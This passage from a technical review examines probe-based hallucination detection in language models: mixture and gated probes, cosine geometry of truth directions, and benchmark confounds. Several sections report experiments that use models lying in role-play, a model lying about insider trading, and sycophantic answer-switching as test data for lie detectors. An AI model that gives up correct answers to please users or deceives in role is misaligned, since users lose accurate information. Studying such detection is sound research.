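Suppose the question-anchored expert estimates a 0.2 chance of error and the answer-anchored expert estimates 0.7. With g = 0.8, the combined estimate is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.30, so the detector accepts the answer. With g = 0.2, the same two estimates combine to 0.60 and the detector flags the answer, so a change in the gate alone can change the result.

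On Llama-3-8B, Mixture-of-Probes raised the AUROC from 0.887 to 0.921 on PopQA and from 0.702 to 0.746 on Natural Questions. These gains of 0.03 to 0.04 are large compared with those of the layer ensembles, but they are gains within a task. The experts could transfer to new tasks better than ordinary probes if the gate separates two mechanisms that operate whenever a model answers a question, but there is no reason to expect this if it mainly adds a second way to predict which trivia answers are right.

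Training the mixture on factual questions and testing it on arithmetic would help to distinguish these possibilities. The four datasets in the main experiments cannot, since they contain only factual questions. Moving the labels to a new task is also difficult, because each label depends on a probe trained on a particular dataset. If that probe is unreliable on arithmetic, its changes of prediction there will be unreliable too. The key words are also harder to identify in arithmetic. In a question about the capital of a state, they are the state and the word "capital", but in a word problem nearly every number and relation may matter.

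### Groups learned from the data

Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLaG*, also assume that hallucinations have several causes, but their method learns the groups during training. FLaG uses a richer input than most probes. It takes the last token's hidden state, the answer's average hidden state, and the difference between the average hidden states of the answer and the prompt. It adds seven numbers that describe the output, including the average and lowest log-probability of the answer's tokens, the average entropy and the answer's length. A small network condenses all of this into one vector r.

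Each of K groups has a prototype c_g, a learned vector that marks the group's place among the possible values of r. FLaG measures the cosine similarity α_g between r and each prototype, then turns the similarities into routing weights:

π_g = exp(α_g/τ) / Σ exp(α_j/τ),

where the sum runs over all the groups. The parameter τ controls how sharply FLaG separates them. With two groups and similarities of 0.6 and 0.2, the weights are 0.98 and 0.02 for τ = 0.1, but 0.60 and 0.40 for τ = 1.

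Each group also has its own linear probe, s_g = w_g·r + b_g, where a positive score means "right". The final score is

s = log Σ π_g exp(s_g).

Ye and colleagues call this log-marginal aggregation. Unlike a weighted average, it lets the highest score dominate, because it exponentiates the scores before averaging them. For two groups with equal weights and scores of +3 and −3, the weighted average is 0, but the log-marginal score is log(0.5 × 20.1 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 2.3, which is a confident prediction of "right".

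Training uses pairs of answers, one right and one wrong, and penalizes FLaG when the wrong answer scores higher. This suits AUROC but doesn't determine the threshold, because adding the same constant to every b_g shifts all the scores equally without changing the penalty. An optional second stage uses unlabelled answers. Within each group, it takes the answers that the group's probe scores highest and lowest and pushes their scores further apart.

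### An optimality theorem and its assumption

Ye and colleagues prove that the best possible detector has the same log-marginal form. Their theorem assumes that right and wrong answers both come from a mixture of K groups. A right answer belongs to group g with probability π₁(g) and a wrong one with probability π₀(g), and within each group, right and wrong answers have their own distributions. For an answer x, let

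ℓ_g(x) = log [p_g(x | right) / p_g(x | wrong)]

be the evidence that x is right, given that it belongs to group g.

By a classical result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best score for separating right from wrong answers is the log-likelihood ratio, log [p(x | right) / p(x | wrong)]. No other detector catches more wrong answers at the same rate of false alarms. Under the mixture assumption, the numerator is

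p(x | right) = Σ π₁(g)·p_g(x | right) = Σ π₁(g)·exp(ℓ_g(x))·p_g(x | wrong).

Bayes' rule gives the chance that x belongs to group g, if x is wrong:

p(g | x, wrong) = π₀(g)·p_g(x | wrong) / p(x | wrong).

Dividing the numerator by p(x | wrong) and substituting this expression yields the theorem:

log-likelihood ratio = log Σ p(g | x, wrong) · exp(ℓ_g(x) + log [π₁(g)/π₀(g)]).

FLaG's score has the same form. Its routing weights approximate p(g | x, wrong), and its linear scores approximate the exponents. The paper also bounds the error of this approximation, and the bound improves as the number of groups grows.

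The theorem is correct, but its assumption is so general that every dataset satisfies it, since a single group (K = 1) already counts as a mixture. The theorem is therefore not evidence that hallucinations come in several kinds. It also does not imply that FLaG beats an ordinary classifier, because any detector that approximates the log-likelihood ratio closely enough is also nearly optimal.

It offers even less support for transfer. The optimal score depends on the proportions π₁(g) and π₀(g), which can change from task to task even if the groups do not. Suppose that in the training tasks, 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones belong to group A. For an answer that clearly belongs to A and has an ℓ_A of 0.5, the optimal score is 0.5 + log 4 = 1.9, so the answer is probably right. In a new task with the proportions reversed, the optimal score for the same answer is 0.5 − log 4 = −0.9,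 so it is probably wrong, but a detector that keeps the old proportions would still call it right. A new threshold would not fully fix this, because answers in the other groups need a different correction. A new task could also include a kind of error that belongs to no existing group, for which FLaG has no probe.

Log-marginal aggregation may even make the detector less reliable on unfamiliar answers. In the simple model, equal weights reproduce the pooled probe, but in FLaG they do not. With eight equally weighted groups, if seven probes give a score of −3 and one gives +3, the total is log[(20.1 + 7 × 0.05)/8] = 0.94, so the detector accepts the answer even though seven probes reject it. If the groups' probes give erratic scores outside their own region, as a borrowed probe often does, one falsely high score would be enough for the detector to accept a hallucination. The formula does not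 prevent this, although FLaG's training might by keeping the scores small.

Ye and colleagues report better detection than earlier methods on several benchmarks, and robust transfer across datasets and language models. The more the datasets differ, the stronger this evidence is that FLaG would transfer to unseen tasks. FLaG's success could also come from its inputs rather than its groups. It adds several measures based on output probabilities to the hidden state, and such measures seem to transfer comparatively well, as Orgad and colleagues' logit baseline and Yang and colleagues' entropies showed. A fair test of the groups would compare FLaG with a single probe that receives the same vector r. Answer length, another of FLaG's inputs, is likely to hurt transfer to any new task where long answers are correct more or less often than in the training data.

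### When a gain on familiar data carries over

If the combined detector scores better than a single probe on new questions from the training task, it is extracting information that the single probe misses. That is enough reason to use it for someone who only needs to check answers to one known kind of question. But the additional information may be specific to that task, and a flexible detector can easily learn it. Relying on this information can lower the detector's score on other data.

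Suresh and colleagues' results on StrategyQA show this clearly, and only the way the language model chose its words changed. The detectors in the table were trained on Llama 7B's greedy answers, in which the model always picks the most probable next token. The last column shows their AUROC on sampled answers, in which the model picks tokens at random according to their probabilities. The detectors are listed roughly from simplest to most complex, starting with the entropy of the output, which requires no training.

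| Detector | Greedy answers | Sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the output | 0.51 | 0.75 |
| Linear probe on one attention head | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| Linear probe on the last layer | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Small neural network on the last layer | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| CLAP | 0.66 | 0.52 |

CLAP did best on greedy answers and worst on sampled ones, where the simpler the probe, the better it did. When the researchers added sampled answers to the training data, CLAP and the linear probe on the last layer both reached 0.86. So the hidden states contained a usable signal that CLAP's design could capture, but training on greedy answers had fitted it to something else.

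This is the most extreme result among the five models. On the other four, CLAP trained on greedy answers scored within about 0.01 of the linear probe or slightly above it when tested on sampled StrategyQA answers, so the more complex detector does not always do worse. But because a change in sampling can reverse the ranking of detectors within one task, a gain of 0.01 or even 0.04 on familiar data is weak evidence of a gain on a task with different questions, answers and required skills.

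## Comparing the directions that probes learn

Azizian and colleagues argue that pooled probes and gated mixtures both fail because the weight vectors of probes for different tasks are nearly perpendicular, which leaves no common direction for a detector to find. If they are right, more training tasks and better gates won't help. But if the tasks do share a direction that these methods missed, a more varied training pool might find it.

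### How small a cosine has to be

The usual way to compare two probes is the cosine similarity of their weight vectors w_A and w_B:

cos θ = (w_A · w_B) / (|w_A| |w_B|).

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Azizian and colleagues found cosines below 0.5 for most pairs of their seven datasets, and above 0.7 for the pair TriviaQA and Natural Questions, which also transferred well. These figures are for Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct. The other two models had similar patterns with even lower cosines.

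The paper calls a cosine below 0.5 "near-orthogonal", which is a loose use of the term. Cosines between random directions in D dimensions have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√D, or 0.017 for this model's 3,584 dimensions. A cosine of 0.3 is therefore 18 standard deviations from zero. This figure somewhat overstates how unusual such a cosine is, because a regularized probe puts most of its weight on the directions in which hidden states vary most. But even if only 100 dimensions matter, the standard deviation is 0.1 and a cosine of 0.3 is still three standard deviations from zero.

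The simple model's unit noise gives a rough idea of how much transfer a given cosine allows. A mass-mean probe borrowed from task A separates the right and wrong answers of task B by

δ_A · δ_B / |δ_A| = |δ_B| cos θ,

so the cosine is the fraction of task B's separation that the borrowed probe keeps. The table applies this to a task whose own probe has an AUROC of 0.92.

| Cosine between the two probes | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1 |
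|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC of the borrowed probe | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.92 |

A cosine of 0.5 thus means a serious loss, but the two tasks still have a lot in common. The tasks in the simple model share a direction by construction, yet their cosine is only 0.26.

Estimation error also lowers cosines. Under the same assumptions, two probes for the *same* task would have a cosine of about 0.58 if each were trained on its own sample of 5,000 answers and each hidden state had 3,584 numbers. A cosine between probes for different tasks therefore means little unless it is compared with the cosine between two probes for the same task.

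*Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) shows how far cosines and transfer can diverge. The study computed mean differences between right and wrong answer options for school science questions (ARC-Challenge), high-school biology questions (from MMLU) and TruthfulQA. Across five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, no cosine exceeded 0.31 and most were below 0.17. The researchers conclude that language models represent different notions of a correct answer in independent subspaces.

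In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the science direction worked well on biology even though its cosine with the biology direction was below 0.16. Choosing the option that scored highest along the science direction was 20 percentage points more accurate than choosing the option to which the model assigned the highest probability. The direction computed from biology questions gave no improvement. Armstrong and colleagues attribute this failure to the small number of biology examples available for calibration (10 to 30 per subject) and their poor quality. If so, the low cosine may reflect a bad estimate of the biology direction more than a real difference between the subjects. Some differences between tasks are probably real, though. On HellaSwag, the science direction lowered accuracy by 11 to 27 points in the three models tested.

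### Correlation, sparse probes and clusters

Azizian and colleagues also plotted the cosine of each pair of probes against the AUROC lost in transfer. More similar probes lost less (r = 0.59), and the researchers call the low similarity "the cause for the performance drops". But the cosine accounts for only 35% of the variation (r²). With unit noise it would account for much more, since the cosine would then determine how much separation remains after transfer. Even a perfect correlation would not identify a cause. For instance, if two datasets differ in format, each probe may learn cues specific to its own format, which would produce both a low cosine and poor transfer.

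The reported p-value (3.8 × 10⁻⁵) also overstates the certainty. It matches a calculation with 42 points, one for each ordered pair of datasets, but these points are far from independent. The cosine is the same in either order, so each value appears twice, and each of the seven probes appears in 12 pairs.

The second geometric argument uses sparse probes, trained with the same penalty on absolute weights that Gao and colleagues used for their neuron classifiers, which sets most weights to zero. The sparse probes detected errors about as well as the ordinary ones, but probes for different tasks used mostly different coordinates of the hidden state. The overlap was under 15% for most pairs of tasks, though it exceeded 30% for TriviaQA and Natural Questions.

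Probes with little overlap may still use the same information. If two coordinates always have almost the same value, the weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) produce almost the same scores and incur exactly the same penalty, so which of them training selects depends on chance variation in the training sample. Probes for two tasks with an identical signal could therefore have no coordinates in common. Hidden states contain many correlated coordinates, which would also explain why the sparse probes lost so little accuracy.

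However, if the choice of coordinates were purely arbitrary, the overlap would be equally small for every pair of probes. The overlap was largest where probes transferred well, so it contains some information about how similar the tasks are. An overlap of 15% could even be evidence of a common signal, because two probes that each used a random 10% of the coordinates would share only about 5% of the coordinates that either one used.

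The clusters in the t-SNE plots are weak evidence about whether a common direction exists, because a task's position does not affect AUROC within the task. Tasks can lie far apart and still have right and wrong answers that differ in the same direction.

Azizian and colleagues also failed to rebuild a task's probe from the other six, which is better evidence because this test measures detection directly. But with unit noise, if the directions were truly orthogonal, every weighted sum of the other six would perform at chance. Azizian and colleagues claim only that the best sum did worse than a task-specific probe.

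### Perpendicular probes with a direction in common

An earlier attempt to explain failed transfer contains a clear counterexample to the geometric argument. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, wanted to know why probes trained on ordinary statements fail on negated ones. They described the hidden state of a statement about topic i as

h ≈ μᵢ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P,

where μᵢ is the average for the topic, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector t_G is a general truth direction. The vector t_P also points from false to true for affirmative statements, but from true to false for negated ones.

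If t_G and t_P are perpendicular unit vectors, the hidden states in the plane they span, measured from the topic average, are as follows.

| Statement | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative ("The city of Paris is in France") | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) |
| Negated ("The city of Paris is not in Australia") | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) |

A mass-mean probe trained on affirmative statements learns the direction (1, 1). It gives both true and false negated statements a score of 0, so it can't tell them apart. A probe trained on negated statements learns the direction (1, −1), which has a cosine of 0 with the first. Yet the direction (1, 0) separates true from false statements perfectly in both groups, and a probe trained on both groups together learns it.

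In the simple model, a cosine of exactly zero would rule out a shared direction, but only because the specific directions in that model are all orthogonal. Here the specific parts oppose each other and cancel the shared part's contribution to the cosine. If t_P is longer than t_G, the cosine becomes negative and each probe ranks the other group backwards, even though the shared direction still works for both groups.

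Bürger and colleagues estimated both directions for LLaMA3-8B from statements on five topics and tested them on a sixth, repeating this for each topic. The general direction had an AUROC close to 1 for both affirmative and negated statements. The other direction had an AUROC close to 1 for affirmative statements and close to 0 for negated ones. Adding sentences joined by "and" or "or", and sentences in German, did not reveal a third important direction. The two directions accounted for only about 10% of the variation in the raw hidden states, so a truth direction can work across topics even when most of the variation is unrelated to truth.

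Their detector also transferred to lies told in role-play. In one scenario, the model acts as an estate agent who knows about a hidden termite problem and has a reason not to mention it. After training only on simple statements, the detector was 94% accurate on 104 clear-cut replies, compared with 79% for ordinary logistic regression. In these scenarios the prompt states the fact the model denies, so the test does not show whether the detector recognizes wrong answers that the model gives for lack of knowledge.

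Two further results limit the claim of universality. When Bürger and colleagues removed both directions from the hidden states, a new probe could still separate true from false statements about cities, using features that did not transfer to other topics. The two-dimensional picture also depends on the layer. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* reports that, in a similar Llama model, the polarity-sensitive direction accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variation at layer 7, against 10% for the general one. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues used, each accounted for about 33%, and in the middle layers the general direction accounted for more. The polarity-sensitive direction's larger share in early layers explains why probes from those layers ranked negated statements backwards.

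### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lying

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* extends this idea to a wider range of data and proposes that hidden states contain truth directions of every degree of generality, from directions that work in all domains to directions that work in only one. A probe trained on one domain learns a mixture of these directions, so it may transfer poorly to other domains even though a general direction exists.

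The five truth types in the study are definitional ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical, logical, fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and ethical. The team then added two kinds of lying. For the sycophantic kind, they recorded the model's answers to science and mathematics questions, then repeated each question with a biography of an expert user who proposed an answer. They counted the reply as a lie if the model abandoned its original answer for a different one the user proposed. For comparison, they used the same question and biography but had the user propose the model's original answer.

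For the expectation-inverted kind, the team prompted the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. True statements violated this instruction, so the team labelled them as lies and false statements as honest.

In Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained and tested on the same domain had AUROCs above 0.95, while probes trained on the five truth types scored only about 0.55 on the two kinds of lying. Yet the joint probe, trained on all the domains, did about as well on each domain as the best single-domain probe.

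The geometry also depended on the language model's training. Probes for four of the truth types had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the 70-billion-parameter base model and 0.62 in the chat version, which had additional training. Two datasets may therefore share more of a direction in one version of a model than in another.

### A cosine that takes the data into account

The same paper argues that the ordinary cosine is a poor measure of similarity because it counts every dimension equally. Hidden states barely vary along most of their dimensions, so a difference between two probes there hardly affects their scores. The paper replaces it with the Mahalanobis cosine:

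cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_AᵀΣw_B / (√(w_AᵀΣw_A) · √(w_BᵀΣw_B)),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states in the test data. If there are only two coordinates and they are uncorrelated, with variances v₁ and v₂, the numerator is v₁a₁b₁ + v₂a₂b₂, where a and b are the weights of the two probes.

Suppose that the first coordinate has a standard deviation of 3 and the second of 0.1, so the variances are 9 and 0.01. Probe A has the weights (1, 3) and probe B has (1, −3). Their ordinary cosine is

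(1 − 9)/10 = −0.8,

which makes them look nearly opposite. Their Mahalanobis cosine is

(9 − 0.09)/(9 + 0.09) = 0.98.

The second figure is the better guide because, in practice, the two probes agree on almost every hidden state. For the hidden state (3, 0.1), probe A gives a score of 3.3 and probe B gives 2.7. For (−3, 0.1), they give −2.7 and −3.3.

The ordinary cosine can also be too high. With the same variances, probes with weights (1, 30) and (−1, 30) have an ordinary cosine of 0.998 but a Mahalanobis cosine of 0, because the terms −1 × 9 = −9 and 900 × 0.01 = 9 cancel. By contrast, the sparse probes (1, 0) and (0, 1) from the earlier example have an ordinary cosine of 0 but a Mahalanobis cosine close to 1, because their two coordinates are nearly always equal.

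In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, the Mahalanobis cosine accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer AUROC across pairs of domains, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. On five kinds of simulated data, the Mahalanobis cosine accounted for at least 95% each time, while the ordinary cosine accounted for between 1% and 55%.

The researchers leave the theoretical reason for this close fit to future work, but much of it follows from the definition of the Mahalanobis cosine. The numerator w_AᵀΣw_B is the covariance of the two probes' scores on the test data, and the denominator is the product of their standard deviations, so the cosine is the correlation between the two sets of scores. One probe comes from the test domain and is almost perfect there. If the other probe's scores correlate strongly with its scores, the other probe must also rank the answers well, and if the correlation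 is negative, it must tend to rank them backwards.

The R² of 0.98 shows that the ordinary cosine is a bad summary, but it does not provide a way to predict transfer to an unseen task. Calculating the Mahalanobis cosine requires a probe trained on labelled answers from the new task, and anyone who has those answers can measure the borrowed probe's AUROC directly.

The Mahalanobis cosine is a better measure, and it undermines the claim by Azizian and colleagues that the directions are orthogonal. It does not change their probes' transfer scores, which do not depend on any cosine. For pairs that transferred badly, the Mahalanobis cosine would presumably be low as well.

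### Removing directions one at a time

To show that general and specific directions coexist, the Spectrum study removed directions from the hidden states and checked what remained. If v is a probe's direction, scaled to length 1, then replacing each hidden state h with

h − (v · h)v

removes everything that this probe could read. A new probe trained on the altered hidden states has to find a different direction, perpendicular to the first.

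In the first stage, the researchers trained a probe on all the domains, removed its direction, and repeated the process. The accuracy of the first direction alone ranged from 85% on logical statements to 100% on a test in which a model lies about insider trading. The next four also worked well across the domains, even though the procedure makes all five directions perpendicular to one another. Two probes can therefore have a cosine of zero even if both are general detectors.

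In the second stage, the researchers removed the general directions and those shared by only some domains, then trained new probes on one domain at a time. Most of these probes were accurate in their own domain and close to chance elsewhere. These domain-specific directions may have little to do with truth. Gemini-3-Pro, another language model, wrote the statements for four of the five truth types and produced the false versions, so a probe could exploit Gemini's wording habits that differ between types. The researchers acknowledge that the generated data may contain such cues.

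In the study's separate erasure experiment, removing one type of truth damaged transfer between some of the others, which suggests that many directions lie between these extremes. A mathematical model fitted to the results assigned most of the signal to directions shared by three to six domains. This is encouraging for pooling, because a new task may reuse directions from some of the old tasks even if no single direction works for every task.

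### Changing the model's answers

The researchers also tested whether these directions affect what a model says. They took 1,024 factual questions from a verified version of SimpleQA and paired each correct answer with a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. They then added a truth direction to the internal state of Llama-3.1-8B at layer 15 and measured the change in

log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer).

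The domain-specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, while the general direction lowered it by 0.07. Since these are logarithms, the probability of the correct answer relative to the wrong one rose by about 5% in the first case and fell by about 7% in the second, and shifts this small rarely change which answer is more probable.

The researchers suggest that the general direction did harm because it mixes factual truth with sycophancy, which is irrelevant to these questions. They also consider the less encouraging possibility that the general direction is only a sum of specific ones, and that the model uses only the specific ones. A detector can read a direction that the model does not use, so the steering result is not an argument against a general probe. But if the general direction is just a sum, it contains a separate rule for each training domain, and there is no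 reason to expect it to work in other domains.

### A shared direction and an unseen task

The joint probe in the Spectrum study was trained on examples from every test domain, so its success does not show that training could find the shared direction without data from the target domain. Before the joint training, the probes for ordinary truth had failed on both kinds of lying, and a user who had no training examples of such lies would see the same failure.

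The joint direction may not track factual correctness. In the expectation-inverted data, a true statement counts as a lie, so a probe that detected only factual truth would rank these statements backwards. A direction that works on both these and ordinary statements must track something else, perhaps whether the model is doing what the context calls for. For detecting hallucinations, the transfer among the five ordinary truth types is more relevant.

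Even that result concerns statements that the model did not write. In the sycophancy data, the model wrote its own replies, but it had just given a different answer, and in the role-play tests it denied facts that it had learned. A model that confuses two novelists by mistake has not learned the correct fact. Its hidden states might still contain signs of uncertainty, but none of these experiments shows that uncertainty and deliberate lying share a direction.

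Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, come closer to testing whether joint training can find a shared direction without data from the target dataset. They trained probes on TruthfulQA alone, then on three datasets, leaving out the test dataset. The table gives the average AUROC on SciQ, CommonsenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday life) and FEVER (claims to verify).

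| Model | Trained on TruthfulQA alone | Trained on three datasets, test dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.39 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.66 | 0.91 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.51 | 0.56 |

Joint training helped all five of the newer models, some of them greatly. It hardly helped GPT-2 Large, a much older model with 774 million parameters. Cho and colleagues point out that their small models were all base models and their larger ones were all instruction-trained, so either size or instruction training could be responsible.

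The averages leave out HaluEval, which makes the test easier because it differs most from the other datasets. The TruthfulQA probes failed most clearly on it, scoring between 0.18 and 0.47, although a probe trained on HaluEval itself reached 0.99. The reported cosine between the two directions had an absolute value of only 0.08. With unit noise, a cosine of −0.08 would give an AUROC of 0.43, so the ordinary cosine cannot explain a score as low as 0.18.

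SciQ and CommonsenseQA are also fairly similar, and when one was the test dataset, the other was in the training pool. FEVER better approximates an unseen task, and judging by the reported averages, results on it were very uneven. Joint training raised the AUROC on FEVER by about 0.49 for Mistral-7B and 0.15 for Qwen2-7B, but slightly lowered it for Llama-3.2-3B.

All the answers in this experiment were ready-made. For Qwen2-7B, the model with the best result, a simpler method scored higher than the pooled probe. The probability that the model assigned to "True" when asked whether an answer was right had an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.95 across the three datasets, while the pooled probe averaged 0.91.

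## Ways a multi-task result can mislead

When a benchmark combines several tasks, a detector can score well just by recognizing which task an answer belongs to. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, found that this effect explains most of the top score on RAGTruth, a benchmark for detecting claims that a source text does not support.

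RAGTruth's three tasks are answering everyday questions, summarizing news, and describing a business from structured data. Human annotators found at least one hallucination in 86% of Llama-2-7B-Chat's business descriptions, compared with 52% of its answers and 46% of its summaries.

The leading detector, ReDeEP, measures how strongly the model attends to the source text and how much its feed-forward components alter the hidden state. Its two versions had AUROCs of 0.73 and 0.75. Dubanowska and colleagues compared them with a rule that flags every business description and nothing else, and the rule scored 0.71. For the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, the rule scored 0.81 and ReDeEP 0.82.

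A probe can easily learn the same rule. The prompts for business descriptions contain data in JSON format, and a linear probe on the last layer recognized these prompts with an AUROC of 1.0. The table shows how much performance remained for Llama-2-7B-Chat when the researchers scored each task separately.

| Detector | All tasks together | Questions | Business descriptions | Summaries | Average of the three |
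|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task type alone | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| ReDeEP | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Azaria and Mitchell's neural network | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Linear probe | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.66 |

The linear probe did best, but it had the advantage of being trained on labelled RAGTruth responses, while ReDeEP uses labels only to tune a few settings.

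Performance on new tasks and datasets was close to random. Linear probes trained on one RAGTruth task averaged 0.52 on the other two. Detectors trained or tuned on all of RAGTruth scored between 0.48 and 0.55 on SQuAD, although SQuAD also consists of questions about a supplied text. A linear probe trained on SQuAD itself scored 0.69.

These results are somewhat weaker evidence than they look. In the test between tasks, the linear probes scored only 0.56 to 0.60 even on their own task, so they were already near chance and their scores had little room to fall. The labels were also made differently. A judging model compared the SQuAD answers with reference answers, while RAGTruth's annotators looked for unsupported claims. Some of the AUROCs may not measure ranking. One classifier flagged every response in five of its six transfer tests and received exactly 0.5 each time, which suggests that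 the team calculated its score from yes-or-no decisions. If so, a bad threshold could hide some ability to rank. Dubanowska and colleagues say that their results do not prove general detection impossible.

### How unequal error rates inflate a pooled score

Suppose two tasks have 1,000 answers each, and 10% of the answers are wrong in task A and 60% in task B. A detector gives every answer from B the same high suspicion score and every answer from A the same low one. Its AUROC within each task is 0.5 because all the scores are tied. On the combined data, AUROC compares each of the 700 wrong answers with each of the 1,300 right ones and counts a tie as half, which gives about 0.77.

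| Wrong answer from | Right answer from | Number of pairs | Credit per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | A | 600 × 900 = 540,000 | 1 |
| A | A | 100 × 900 = 90,000 | 0.5 |
| B | B | 600 × 400 = 240,000 | 0.5 |
| A | B | 100 × 400 = 40,000 | 0 |

The pooled AUROC is (540,000 + 45,000 + 120,000)/910,000 = 0.77. Almost two thirds of the pairs compare answers from different tasks, and the detector ranks most of these correctly without any information about individual answers. In RAGTruth's test set, 82% of the business descriptions and about 34% of the other responses contain a hallucination. With these rates, the same calculation gives 0.71, which is the score of Dubanowska and colleagues' rule.

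Pooling can also make a good detector look bad. If a detector ranks the answers perfectly within each task but scores every answer in task A as more suspect than any answer in task B, its pooled AUROC is only 0.41.

Calculating AUROC for each task separately and then averaging fixes this. The first detector then gets 0.5 and the second gets 1. Knowing that business descriptions are often wrong is useful, but a list of error rates by task provides that information without a probe. If every task in the training data has the same proportion of wrong answers, a probe can't reduce its loss by identifying the task alone.

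The problem can recur within a task, because questions differ in difficulty just as tasks do. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, tested several ways of predicting whether a generated program is correct, including probes, on Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b. The predictors transferred fairly well between two programming benchmarks, but largely by recognizing problems on which the model tends to fail. They were much worse at distinguishing correct from incorrect programs for the same problem. Recognizing hard problems is enough to decide which answers need checking, but it doesn't help choose among answers to the same question.

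### Answer length

A common labelling method compares the words of a reply with those of the gold answer. One version, ROUGE-L F1, combines recall (the share of the gold answer's words that the reply contains in order) with precision (the share of the reply's words that match). If the gold answer is "Hartford", the reply "Hartford" scores 1. The reply "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford" has a recall of 1 but a precision of 1/6, so its F1 is 2/7, or about 0.29. Researchers often count an answer as wrong if it scores below 0.3 or 0.5, so this correct reply would be labelled a hallucination because it is a full sentence.

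If a labelling method tends to mark long replies as hallucinations, a probe trained on its labels can learn to flag long replies, and doing so will raise its score on test data labelled the same way. Santilli and colleagues found that the ranking of logistic regression probes against other detectors changed dramatically with the labelling method.

Length remains a cue even with better labels, because wrong answers may really be longer. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) used a judging model to label answers from Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on three question-answering datasets. The length of a single reply had an average AUROC of 0.67 for Llama and 0.69 for Mistral. Semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ, scored 0.77 and 0.73. Length ranked last in Santilli and colleagues' benchmark, which is compatible with these results because a detector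 can rank last and still beat chance.

When wrong answers tend to be longer than right ones, a probe can use length to detect them, but a probe that relies on length will fail on any task where they aren't longer. Measuring AUROC separately among answers of similar length can check for this. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) divides the answers into four equal groups by length. The share of hallucinations rises from 45% in the shortest group to 70% in the longest, but the detector's AUROC stays between 0.955 and 0.980 in all four, so length cannot explain its performance.

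### Wrong answers written by another model

Liu and colleagues built part of their pool by taking right answers from a dataset and having a language model invent the wrong ones. This is convenient, but a classifier can then separate the two by style. The hallucinated answers in *HaluEval* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark, were also generated automatically. In its question-answering part, hallucinated answers average 66 characters and right ones 14, according to *Chainpoll* (2023). Ninety per cent of the right answers are shorter than 25 characters, compared with only 5% of the hallucinated ones, so a rule that flags everything longer would have a balanced accuracy of about 92%.

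*PARALLAX* (2026) measures how well a baseline can detect hallucinations from the text of the answers alone. The baseline's AUROC was 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on legal questions, 0.71 on medical ones and 0.69 on TruthfulQA. Hidden states also encode the text that the model has read, so a probe can exploit the same differences between answers. *PARALLAX* proposes counting a detector's result as evidence only if it beats the text baseline by more than 0.05.

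Cho and colleagues' probe reached an AUROC of 0.99 on HaluEval, but that result does not clearly pass this test. Their TruthfulQA probes ranked HaluEval's answers backwards, and this too may reflect the style of the answers more than their truth.

If the same model wrote the wrong answers for both the training tasks and the held-out task, a probe can learn that model's style in training and recognize it in the test. The probe would then appear to work on unseen tasks even if it detected none of the errors that a language model makes on its own.

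The most direct solution is to use the tested model's own answers. In *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) first reproduced Azaria and Mitchell's accuracy of 83% on Llama-2-7b, then replaced the randomly chosen false statements with ones plausible to the model. Accuracy fell to 74% with the original training data and 77% with the new data.

They then had the model answer each TriviaQA question ten times and kept only questions it got right about half the time. Classifiers of the same design, trained and tested on these answers, were only 59% accurate. The classifier cannot succeed here by recognizing hard questions, since the model gave both right and wrong answers to every question.

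However, 59% probably underestimates how well such a classifier would work in ordinary use, because the selection removes all questions that the model reliably gets right or wrong. Cavus and colleagues did the opposite and dropped the questions with mixed answers, which probably made their scores too high. A fair test of everyday performance would include both kinds of question in their natural proportions.

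### Correctness or the model's own judgement

Even with the model's own answers and good labels, a probe may detect whether the model would endorse its answer rather than whether the answer is correct. Endorsement and correctness usually agree, so a high AUROC doesn't show which one the probe detects. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, studied the cases where they disagree.

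Lu used four instruction-trained models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and two tasks, mathematics problems and questions about film actors. Each model answered every question eight times. For each question with at least one right and one wrong answer, Lu picked one of each at random and asked the model whether it believed each answer was correct. Lu kept only the pairs where the model was confident about both judgements. The probe used the hidden state at the end of the answer, before the model saw the question about its belief.

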